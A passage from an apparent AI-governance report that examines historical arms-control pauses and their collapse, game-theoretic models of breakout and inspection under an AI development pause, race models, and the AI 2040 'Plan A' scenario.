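The monopoly would at least have a stronger model for defence. Under a moratorium, the risk from theft would depend mainly on when the moratorium began. If it began while the best models were still safe enough for public use, a thief would gain little beyond what open-weight models already offered. If companies had already trained a model that could do AI research by itself, the moratorium would be reliable only if every copy were kept secure or destroyed.

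## Historical cases of pauses and treaties that ended

Other technologies have a longer record of pauses that ended. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, searched that record in 2023 for examples of overhang and reported finding none.

Heninger set three conditions for an overhang. Something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had to stop its progress. An important input, like engines for cars or chips for AI, had to keep improving in the meantime. After the pause, progress had to be faster than before until it returned to its old trend. Heninger searched several hundred graphs from two collections, one of 21 case studies of technological records and the other of 135 production histories, most of which gave costs and quantities. Heninger also looked for technologies that a government had banned and then fully legalised.

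The closest match to a capability overhang was the land speed record. Apart from a new record in 1947, there was little progress between 1939 and 1963. During that time air forces acquired jet engines, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years before progress stopped again, without quite reaching the trend of the 1920s and 1930s. Few people were spending serious money on the record, so in a more important field somebody might have tried the new technology earlier.

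Optical fibre capacity stalled and then jumped back to its trend, as it might after a pause ended, but the delay was technical because the next generation of cable needed three changes to work at once. OpenAI's recovery after two years of trouble with pretraining, as gw describes it, would be a similar case.

Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, looked like a promising example of overhang because industry generally improved a great deal in those years and distillers abroad kept working. Heninger could not find comparable figures for the cost of alcohol before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheap.

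Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely (strict guidelines replaced the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA experiments, for example). Investors and skilled staff leave a banned field, and the staff are slow to come back. A ban also removes customers for the field's inputs, so those inputs improve more slowly.

The negative answer is weaker than several hundred graphs suggest, because most of those technologies never went through a pause imposed from outside and so could not have shown an overhang. Heninger discusses only two clear cases of such a pause followed by a full release, the war and Prohibition. The war produced a partial catch-up, and Prohibition has no usable cost data.

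The usual objection is that AI differs from most technologies because its main input, computing power, keeps getting cheaper without it. Heninger replies that AI is one of the largest markets for graphics chips and the only market for some specialised ones, whereas record-breaking cars use almost none of the world's jet engines. This is a fair reason to doubt that chips would improve at the same rate without demand from AI. But the land speed record is also the only case where the input clearly advanced on its own, and the only one where a jump followed. AI under a pause would fall somewhere in between, since companies running existing models would keep buying chips.

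Readers then suggested the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as a counterexample. Heninger checked tonnage figures for the great powers, which suggested an overhang in the US Navy between the wars, possibly one in the Italian navy, and none elsewhere. US tonnage grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945 by those figures. A naval history specialist persuaded Heninger not to trust them, because they mix warships with supply vessels and in places seem to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger kept the original conclusion but accepted that the US Navy might be an exception.

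Treaties resemble a consolidation regime more closely than car races do, because rivals agree to hold back and each has to worry about the others. Each treaty raises three questions that need separate answers: whether capability ended up above the old trend, whether more actors entered, and whether the collapse did more harm than having no agreement would have.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

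At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, which put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend US tests from 31 October while the two sides negotiated. Both hurried through a last round of tests, and by early November testing had stopped, without a treaty or inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* has figures for what followed.

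| Year | All countries | Soviet Union | United States | Britain and France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 55 | 16 | 32 | 7 |
| 1958 | 116 | 34 | 77 | 5 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 71 | 59 | 10 | 2 |
| 1962 | 178 | 79 | 96 | 3 |
| 1963 | 50 | 0 | 47 | 3 |

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 40 tests in about two months. Before resuming, it had accumulated untested designs, questions that only an explosion could answer, and prepared test sites, and little of this was visible. The United States Intelligence Board's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), written that week, judged that Soviet leaders had probably made the decision in late July, after many months of work on the sites. It also judged that missile defence was the most urgent technical reason for testing and that the Berlin crisis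 had settled the timing. Time's *The Atom* reported that most experts believed the preparations had taken at least a year.

The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks, but it was not ready to test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet series began. In The White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), an address to the nation, President Kennedy said that top scientists will not concentrate for years on an experiment that may never take place, and that large laboratories cannot remain on alert in case another government breaks its word. He said officials had thoroughly explored staying ready to test and found it "impossible of execution". A party that plans to break out can therefore start sooner than one that means to comply, because it knows the date and can keep its team busy while the other loses its people.

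The number of tests did not return to its old trend. Even with the rush at the end, the world averaged 63 tests a year from 1959 to 1962, compared with about 86 a year in 1957 and 1958. But the bombs were bigger. By total explosive power, 1962 and 1961 were the most active years of atmospheric testing ever, ahead of 1958, according to a UN committee's *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*. One Soviet bomb had a yield of 50 megatons, equal to 50 million tons of TNT.

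The tests improved Soviet weapons, but only to a limited extent. The Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group (1962), a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe, studied debris and other data from the explosions. Much of its report is still secret, but the published part discusses nine tests of between 1.5 and 5 megatons. Three appeared to be checks on devices from 1958, a fourth device was very similar to one from that year, and two showed modest but significant improvements. The other three left markedly different debris, which suggests new designs. The panel called the technology highly sophisticated but thought the Soviets would need more tests to match the lightest American warheads.

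Kennedy told the public that the Soviet test series had brought "substantial gains" but not superiority. He was announcing new American tests and had an incentive to exaggerate the Soviet threat, so his statement that the Soviets had not gained superiority is believable. *Time* reported that few people in Washington doubted the US lead had been "badly cut". Later classified reviews were less alarming. The NSAM 205 Committee (1963), a US government group that assessed the Soviet tests of 1962, found no advance of major military significance in the medium yields it examined that February, and reached much the same conclusion about small fission weapons in August.

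France first tested a nuclear weapon in February 1960, while the moratorium was still in force, and China followed in October 1964. Neither had promised to refrain from testing. Both had started their weapons programmes before the moratorium collapsed, so the collapse did not prompt them to seek nuclear weapons, but the moratorium had not stopped them either.

The tests of 1961 and 1962 spread radioactive fallout across the northern hemisphere, but the moratorium should be compared with uninterrupted testing. Four more years at the 1958 rate would have meant 464 tests instead of 252, probably including some very large ones. In August 1963, less than two years after the breach, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground. It is hard to argue that the moratorium left the world worse off than no agreement would have, though the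 United States lost time and Kennedy promised never again to offer a moratorium without inspection.

### The naval limits and the building that followed

The Washington Naval Treaty, signed on 6 February 1922, limited the construction of battleships, battlecruisers and aircraft carriers (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Washington Naval Treaty*). The five leading naval powers agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to scrap many of those they had. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of large warships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. A 1930 treaty extended the pause in battleship building by five years and also limited smaller ships. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and both agreements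 expired on 31 December 1936.

Countries cheated on the treaty throughout, and Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) describes Japan's cheating as extensive. It estimates that a navy could conceal an excess of perhaps 30 per cent over a ship's declared weight, but not much more. The United States also bent the rules, listing two carriers at 33,000 tons that displaced 36,000. The treaty still limited the number of ships, which no country could hide.

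Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day treaty limits allowed, and they took about four years to enter service. They carried only 14-inch guns, the limit in a successor treaty that Britain, France and the United States had signed in 1936. According to the Navy General Board, that limit would lapse if any of the five original treaty powers failed to ratify by April 1937. Japan was never likely to ratify, but Britain had already chosen its guns by the time the limit lapsed. Japan started the *Yamato* in November 1937, at roughly 64,000 tons and with 18-inch guns, and completed it in December 1941.

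The United States was slow to build up. The U.S. Naval Institute (1938) calculated that by June 1939 Congress would have funded only 69 per cent of the modern tonnage that the old treaties allowed, and 40 per cent of the battleships. From 1922 to 1934 the country had deliberately built below its limits, hoping that others would do the same. New ships also needed authorisation before Congress could consider funding them, and authorisation alone took eleven steps. At the 1939 rate, the navy would not have started the last of the ships already authorised until 1946.

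The US Navy under the interwar naval treaties is a doubtful example of overhang. A treaty can create overhang only if it prevents growth that would otherwise happen, and for most of the period Congress limited the navy more tightly than the treaties did. The main expansion began in July 1940, just after the fall of France, when Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 70 per cent. Carrier strength grew several times over by 1945, but the United States would have built many carriers in any war with Japan, even if there had never been a treaty, and would have had far fewer without the war.

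Battleships built after the naval treaties lapsed did not clearly exceed the pre-treaty trend. Before the Washington Conference, Japan was building a fleet of eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, the United States was planning to overtake the Royal Navy, and British designers had drawn up a battleship with 18-inch guns. An unrestrained race might have produced a ship like the *Yamato* in the 1920s. The treaty's holiday on battleship construction also reduced the capacity to catch up. Naval Gazing says it severely damaged the private British yards that built battleships. Admiral Beatty, one of Britain's delegates, had argued unsuccessfully for slow, steady construction instead.

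The lapse did not produce a new naval power. Germany was rebuilding its fleet by then, but it had rejected the limits of a different treaty, the Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed it after the First World War.

Whether the collapse was worse than having no treaty depends mostly on Japan. Naval Gazing calls the Washington treaty "clearly a good thing for everyone", since it stopped an expensive race and kept Britain and the United States from falling out. But it also allowed Japan 60 per cent of the American tonnage when Japan's economy was only 18 per cent as large. Without the treaty, the United States could have outbuilt Japan by a wide margin in the 1920s, and Japan might then have been less willing to attack in 1941. This assumes Congress would have funded the ships, and it did not fund even those the treaty permitted.

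### Iran's breakout time before and after 2018

Governments tried to measure the danger from Iran's nuclear program by its "breakout time", the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. This excludes the work of turning the uranium into a usable weapon, which would probably take months more.

In 2015 the US government put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The nuclear deal that Iran signed that July with six world powers was meant to extend it to at least a year, to give other governments time to notice and respond. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers want, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched material. It stopped using about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but stored them instead of destroying them. It could also continue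 some research on faster models, so the deal left an overhang of both hardware and know-how.

The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran had kept to the deal's limits. Iran stayed within them for more than a year, then began exceeding them in July 2019. It began enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April. Most of the effort in enrichment comes at the beginning, so uranium at 60 per cent has already undergone nearly all the enrichment work that a bomb requires. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran's breakout time had fallen from about 12 months in 2018 to about 12 days.

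Twelve days is much less than the two or three months of 2015, so Iran's capability passed its old level, but it is less clear whether it passed the level it would have reached without a deal. Iran had already been enriching to 20 per cent before negotiations began to restrain it in late 2013, and with no deal it might have reached 60 per cent years sooner. It took about three and a half years to get from its first breach to the position Kahl described, partly because it was using each step as a bargaining counter. By then, the time left to respond was so short that another government might have had to act on suspicion.

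No other country acquired a bomb as a result, though Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would follow if Iran built one. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Supporters of the deal see the war as a consequence of abandoning it. Critics answer that some of the main limits would have expired after ten years and others after fifteen, so the deal only postponed the same crisis while Iran kept its centrifuges and expertise. Israel had also threatened to attack before any deal existed. On balance the years of restraint seem to have been worthwhile, since Iran was already close to a bomb's worth of uranium when they began. But inspectors lost much of their access from 2021, and the world knew less about Iran's programme at the end than it had while the deal was working.

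### The expiry of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It entered into force in February 2011, gave both sides seven years to reach that limit, and was to last ten years, with a single extension of up to five. The two governments extended it by the full five years, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and accused the United States of breaking the terms (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Finke considers its predecessor, the START treaty of 1991, perhaps the closest existing parallel to an agreement that limits AI.

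Both countries are known to keep large numbers of warheads in storage, and many of their missiles can carry more than they do. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2023 that each side could roughly double its deployed arsenal by loading stored warheads. Bombers could be loaded within days or weeks, while some land-based missiles would take much longer. Neither country has to invent or manufacture anything first, which makes this the purest hardware overhang of the four cases.

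Ten months after the treaty's expiry, it is too early to say whether deployed forces will exceed their earlier trend. The expiry has not created a new nuclear power. China's arsenal has been growing for years, but the treaty never covered it. Much of the damage came before the treaty expired, because Russia's suspension had already stopped the inspections and data exchanges that let each side check the other's numbers.

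Even a doubling might change the balance less than it sounds. Each side can load its spare weapons in response to the other, and each already has enough weapons to retaliate after an attack. This would not hold for two AI projects if the first to restart could build a lead that the second could never close.

### How far these cases carry over to AI

These four cases show that a broken agreement doesn't always send capability above its old trend, and that a collapse can do harm. They are too few to estimate how often any outcome occurs.

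The cases in this section are famous agreements that visibly ended. Including agreements that held or that failed in secret would give a different impression. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006, a plain case of breakout by a new actor, but almost all the treaty's other members have stayed in. The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention, as Boris Yeltsin later admitted, yet that agreement never collapsed.

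The effect of an overhang is hard to separate from the effect of the hostility that ended the agreement. The Berlin crisis helped end the test moratorium and also gave both sides a reason to test as much as they could. Japan's ambitions in Asia helped end the naval limits and also led to the war for which the United States built up its Pacific fleet. Analysts can therefore easily blame the overhang for weapons that the rivals would have built anyway. An AI regime would probably also break down when governments were already frightened of one another.

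Weapons programmes also depend on industrial work that outsiders can see. A battleship sat on its slipway for years. American aircraft collected debris from Soviet explosions, and Iran's enrichment needed large halls full of centrifuges that inspectors could count. A new data centre is just as conspicuous, but an existing one looks much the same from outside whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model. Other governments might therefore not get the months or years of warning they had in these cases.

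The largest difference is that none of these technologies, including warheads and battleships, sped up its own development. The United States could therefore fall almost eight months behind in atmospheric testing and still be ahead in important kinds of warhead. If AI systems were doing the research, a rival with the same head start might pull further ahead each week, and Forethought fears that the decisive part could take only a small fraction of that time.

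## Mathematical models of breakout from a pause

A breakout succeeds if the defector gets far enough ahead before anyone can respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for two countries that agree to stop improving their best AI systems but keep adding chips, as a simple cap on training runs could allow. One country starts six months ahead. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, finds that such an agreement can become unworkable even if neither country's AI changes. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months.

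### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Suppose at first that only the leader stops. The follower then closes the gap in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of progress each month, *a*. It also benefits from diffusion, the spread of methods that the leader has already developed, which closes a fixed share, *d*, of whatever gap remains. If the gap is *G*:

*follower's monthly progress = a + d × G*

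Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide and fades as it closes, because there is less left to copy. To find the catch-up time, add *a/d* to the gap. This sum shrinks exponentially at the rate *d*, and the follower draws level when the sum has fallen to *a/d*. By then it has shrunk by a factor of 1 + *u*, where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stopped. The catch-up time is therefore

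*T = ln(1 + u) / d*

where ln is the natural logarithm.

For example, a follower might be six months behind the leader and have kept pace with it until the halt. If *u* is about 3.9, diffusion supplied 80 per cent of the follower's progress and its own research 20 per cent. Diffusion was then worth 0.8 months of progress each month on a gap of six months, so *d* is about 13 per cent a month. The catch-up time is ln(4.9) divided by 0.133, or 12 months. The follower closes about two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six to close the rest, mostly through its own research.

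A follower that relied entirely on its own research would catch up in six months. The catch-up time therefore depends heavily on *u*, which nobody has measured. Gan took both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, and worked backwards to the ratio that would make them consistent. The 12 months is an input to the model, so the model does not confirm it. For the follower to catch up in the same 12 months, diffusion would have to supply 94 per cent of its progress if the true lead were four months, and 58 per cent if it were eight.

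### Why the time to respond shrinks

The full model adds growth in computing power. It measures capability on a scale from 0 (an AI that can automate machine learning engineering) to 1 (an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field). A developer going at full speed gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months, and the second half takes only about three months because better AI speeds up the research. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a developer needs four times as many chips to go twice as fast. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months, which is faster than the world's stock of AI chips has grown recently, so research speed at any given level of capability doubles every year.

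If both countries pause, the gap between their best systems stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating after a year can do its own research twice as fast as it could have on the first day. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. It falls by less than half each year because extra chips don't speed up diffusion.

The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. A promise to detect cheating within ten months would be good enough at the start of the pause, but a year later the follower would have overtaken the leader before the inspectors reported. Anyone who judged the agreement by comparing the two countries' models would see no change over that year.

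In this model, the hardware overhang matters because chips that accumulate during the pause shorten the warning that the other side would get. A ban on new chips would prevent this. If the follower's computing power did not grow, its catch-up time would be the same whenever it decided to cheat. Secret progress on algorithms could still shorten that time, but the model assumes that a country makes none while it is complying.

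### When inspection costs more than the agreement is worth

If the window shortens, the parties can preserve the agreement by paying for more inspection. To find out when they would stop paying, Gan models a single round of decisions as a game with four possible payoffs for each country. Surviving is worth 1 and controlling the most advanced AI is worth 4, with control split equally if both countries comply or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither country advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

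| What happens to a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats and nobody responds in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other cheats | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspection, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5. Inspection helps because a country that learns of cheating in time would rather restart and get 1.0 than keep waiting and get 0.6. This makes its threat to restart credible, and a country caught cheating also gets 1.0.

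A country that cheats gets a payoff of 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if it fails, while one that complies gets 2.5 for certain. Cheating has the lower expected payoff if its chance of success is below 68 per cent (1.5 divided by 2.2), so inspectors need only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat within the response window. If they make findings at random at an average rate of *m* a month and the window is *w* months long, *m × w* must be at least 0.383 to deter cheating. With a 12-month window, that means 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

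A country will spend no more on inspection than it gains from the agreement, which is 2.5 minus 1.0, or 1.5. Of this, 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. Gan sets the cost of inspection at 27 × *m* for each country, so neither will fund more than 0.056 findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by this maximum gives the shortest window at which cooperation is still worthwhile, 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9.

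| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, the parties could still deter cheating, but each would be left with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing. This can happen without either country becoming more hostile or ambitious. The agreement can also fail earlier, because racing remains a stable outcome throughout. If each government expects the other to cheat, each does best by cheating too.

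### Which changes would make the agreement last longer

| Change to the main example | Cooperation pays until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
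| The leader would get 60 per cent of control in a race | Month 2.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never starts |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | Month 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | It never starts |

Halving the cost of inspection has the largest effect, making the agreement last until month 31.8. A follower that started cheating after that could not catch up before the pause is due to end at month 36, so this kind of cheating would no longer be a danger.

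Matched safety research means that the follower does as much safety research as the leader and inspectors verify this. In Gan's simulations, it lowers the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same reduction to the game lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 6.8 per cent and raises the payoff from compliance from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and each country willing to pay more for inspection, so a window of 5.44 months becomes long enough. The benefit would remain even if the cost of inspection rose by up to 27 per cent.

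Agreements between near equals are much harder to sustain. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much inspection as in the main example. If the two countries are level in capability, one that cheats pulls ahead immediately, so the agreement depends on how long a lead it needs before the other can no longer recover. At the original cost of inspection, the agreement can start only if that lead is at least 6.89 months. Cheaper inspection matters most here, since halving the cost lowers that minimum to 3.45 months.

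The main example probably assumes too weak a follower. The follower's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's speed. The model assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so this follower would have only 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that China has about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States, which under the same rule would let it do research at 37 per cent of the American speed. Gan calculates that cooperation would end in month 8 with a follower at 27 per cent and in month 2.5 with one at 42 per cent, so with a more realistic follower the agreement might last only a few months.

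Slower growth in computing power would delay the end of cooperation, but not by enough to make up for this. If two countries are equal and a 12-month lead is decisive, cooperation would end at about month 17 with computing power growing 2.6-fold a year, compared with month 12.4 with fourfold growth.

The parties could also try to weaken the follower's ability to catch up. Halving the rate of diffusion, for example through better security, would lengthen the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would lengthen it to 13.3. The second change has a smaller effect at the start of a pause, but its effect builds up over time.

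### Is a sudden jump more dangerous?

The game takes the risk of catastrophe as given. Gan's wider model derives it from an equation for the hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it has not happened already:

*hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)*

Here *h* is what Gan calls state hazard, the danger of having a system of a given capability in use. Step hazard, *k*, is the danger of each further unit of capability, which arises because nobody yet knows how the stronger system will behave. Both depend on how capable the system is. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards in the same proportion. With the values Gan chose, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard.

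*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), a companion paper, works out what this implies about the speed of development. A developer that goes twice as fast faces twice the step hazard each month for half as many months, so its total step hazard is the same. Its total state hazard is lower because it spends less time with each system before reaching the next. If safety knowledge is left out, then, a sudden jump is no more dangerous than steady progress and may be slightly safer, but the overhang objection depends on the jump being more dangerous. Within this model, speed can do harm only by leaving less time to gain safety knowledge.

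The comparison between the two five-year worlds described earlier depends heavily on how much researchers learn from frozen models. In the steady world, capability rises for 60 months. In the frozen world, it stays flat for 48 months, then rises by the same amount in 12. Suppose each unit of capability carries the same step hazard, and safety research in both worlds cuts the hazard of later steps by 8.3 per cent every month. Total step hazard then falls to 19 per cent of what it would have been without safety research in the steady world, and to 1 per cent in the frozen world. If research on frozen models taught nothing, the frozen world's figure would be 62 per cent, more than three times the steady world's.

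The two worlds come out equal if a month of research during the freeze is worth about 28 per cent of a month during the climb. That threshold is low, but it rises if most of the danger comes near the end of the climb. If all the danger came with the last step, a month during the freeze would have to be worth as much as a month during the climb, because only the knowledge available at that step would matter.

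People who fear an overhang could also reject the equation's form. In the equation, ten small steps carry the same total danger as one large step if they cover the same distance with the same safety knowledge. It therefore leaves out the repeated testing and correction that Belrose's case against a pause depends on, so it cannot show that Belrose is wrong.

Faster development also concentrates the risk into a shorter period. At full speed without a pause, three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months, and the final hazard rate is high enough that a month at that rate would carry a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe. Governments would have very little time to react to a warning, even if the total risk were no greater than on a slower path.

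If a pause ends as planned, developers could use their stored chips to proceed more cautiously instead of faster. In Gan's scenario, a developer that waits a year has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the original rate of progress with one-eighth of its chips instead of half and put the rest into safety research. A year of nothing but safety research followed by this slower restart leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, even if safety research is about 30 per cent less productive than assumed. Going at full speed from the beginning carries a 75 per cent chance. The monthly hazard still doubles on the day development resumes. After a collapse, no rule would stop developers from using all their chips to go faster.

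In Gan's simulations of two countries, the global risk is 80 per cent if both race from the start and 27 per cent if they pause together for a year. A two-year pause lowers it to 7 per cent and a three-year pause to 2.3 per cent. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to reach the top ends the danger from the other's AI as well, perhaps by intervening to stop it. If the other country instead continues to the top, the risk is 79 per cent with a two-year pause and 99 per cent with a race.

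### How much weight the dates can bear

The date of 18.9 months depends heavily on assumed values and is not a forecast. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and calls the other national values illustrative too. If control were worth 6 instead of 4, the same calculation would require a window of 8.6 months, and cooperation would end at about month 12.

The risks in the game are also much lower than those in the simulations. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, the agreement cannot begin until month 6.1 and ends at month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause then reduces the danger of a race enough to make the threat credible.

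The 75 per cent risk used in those simulations comes from the AI Futures Project and is well above the medians of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers, although the surveys worded their questions differently. If the risk at full speed were 25 per cent, the countries would gain so little from cooperating that the agreement would last only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if inspection cost half as much. Governments that think the danger is modest would therefore have little reason to support a pause, even if inspections worked well.

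In the main example, the minimum level of inspection needed to deter cheating still leaves a country that cheats with a 68 per cent chance of success. No government would cheat if all of them made the calculation in the game, but one that values control more highly, or overestimates its ability to hide, may try. Reducing its chance of success to 50 per cent at the start of the pause would lower each country's payoff by 1.56, slightly more than the whole gain from cooperation. Reducing it to 10 per cent would lower each country's payoff by 5.2.

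Whether a breakout succeeds also depends on whether success means taking the lead or reaching the top first. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader within a year, but then it has nobody to copy and its own research is slow. Even if the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, it reaches the top at month 39.6, before the follower. The follower's breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use its better AI for a cyberattack before the leader recovers.

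That makes cheating by the leader more important. Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond. If this window also shrinks as chips accumulate, and the leader needs 12 months of full-speed progress to win, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

The model also leaves out false alarms, which might start a race that nobody wanted, and the security risks of letting a rival's inspectors into data centres. It covers only one round of decisions, whereas governments that expect to renew an agreement many times have more reason to keep it. The direction of the main result is more robust than the dates. In every variation Gan tried, any response window that existed at the start was shorter after two years of growing computing power.

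### What happens once the race restarts

In Gan's game, a race is a single outcome with a fixed risk. Other models represent how carefully the racers would behave, which matters more when a regime expires and many developers restart together.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The teams differ in skill, and each can gain speed by cutting back on safety. Only the winner's AI matters, and the chance of disaster depends on how much safety the winner gave up. When all the teams can see each other's skill, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of complete safety. The leader therefore takes no precautions when the top two teams are equally skilled.

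The chance of disaster in this model is 67 per cent with two teams and 89 per cent with eight, assuming that enmity is at its highest and skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The percentages mean little, but the model supports the earlier worry about a pause that erodes the leader's advantage.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams often take more risks when they know one another's abilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualify this result by adding luck to the model. If a slightly better team is almost certain to win, openness is dangerous because close rivals cut back on safety to get ahead. If luck plays a larger part, openness makes the race safer on balance, because rivals that find they are far apart compete less. Secrecy can also drive a race. In the 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet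 Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect skill to matter more than luck when a technology improves on an existing one. This would apply soon after a collapse, when developers would be repeating work that others had already done. The inspections that had sustained the agreement would also have shown the parties how close their capabilities were. If they were nearly level, they would resume development under the conditions in which these models predict the least caution. Reducing inspections would not be a good remedy, because in Gan's model they are necessary to prevent breakout.

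*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), a third paper by the same economist, compares three competing companies with three that follow a common speed rule. The competitors go from automated engineering to superhuman science in 18 months, while those following the rule take 69. Gan chose the strength of competition to produce the 18-month figure, so it is not evidence of how fast companies would race after a collapse. The paper is more informative about restraint by a single company. When one company slows to the speed of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way to that speed, so one careful developer could not replace a regime that had ended.

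In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence, given that some will die of other causes in the meantime. The paper lists an overhang in chips and algorithms among the ways a pause could backfire, but does not model a breakout. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. The paper therefore often favours an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years.

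A short, late pause leaves less time for chips to accumulate. In Gan's model, however, it would be harder to enforce because a cheat would have so little left to do. If two equal countries stopped halfway up the capability scale, either could secretly reach the top in about three months. The agreement would need a longer window than that, even if inspection cost half as much. A pause of a few weeks could avoid the problem by ending before a cheat could finish. Even a pause that short might be worthwhile, because Bostrom expects the fastest period of safety research to last only weeks or months.

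## Scenario exercises and expert estimates: the debate over Plan A

Gan's model reduces a regime to two countries and a few assumed payoffs. It leaves out who inspects the data centres, what a president does when inspectors report a breach, and what happens to the chips afterwards. Scenario writers try to supply these details by describing a possible future year by year. The fullest attempt for a regime of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened. Its authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

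### What the two governments would agree to

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, summarises the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and move them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The authors think the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training models in these data centres, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate.

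In the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as good as the best human experts, the governments stop raising the ceiling. Those AIs then work on alignment under heavy guard. Development resumes around 2040, though the pause can continue if alignment is still unsolved. Unlike a monopoly, Plan A keeps many companies at the frontier, but it becomes a moratorium partway through.

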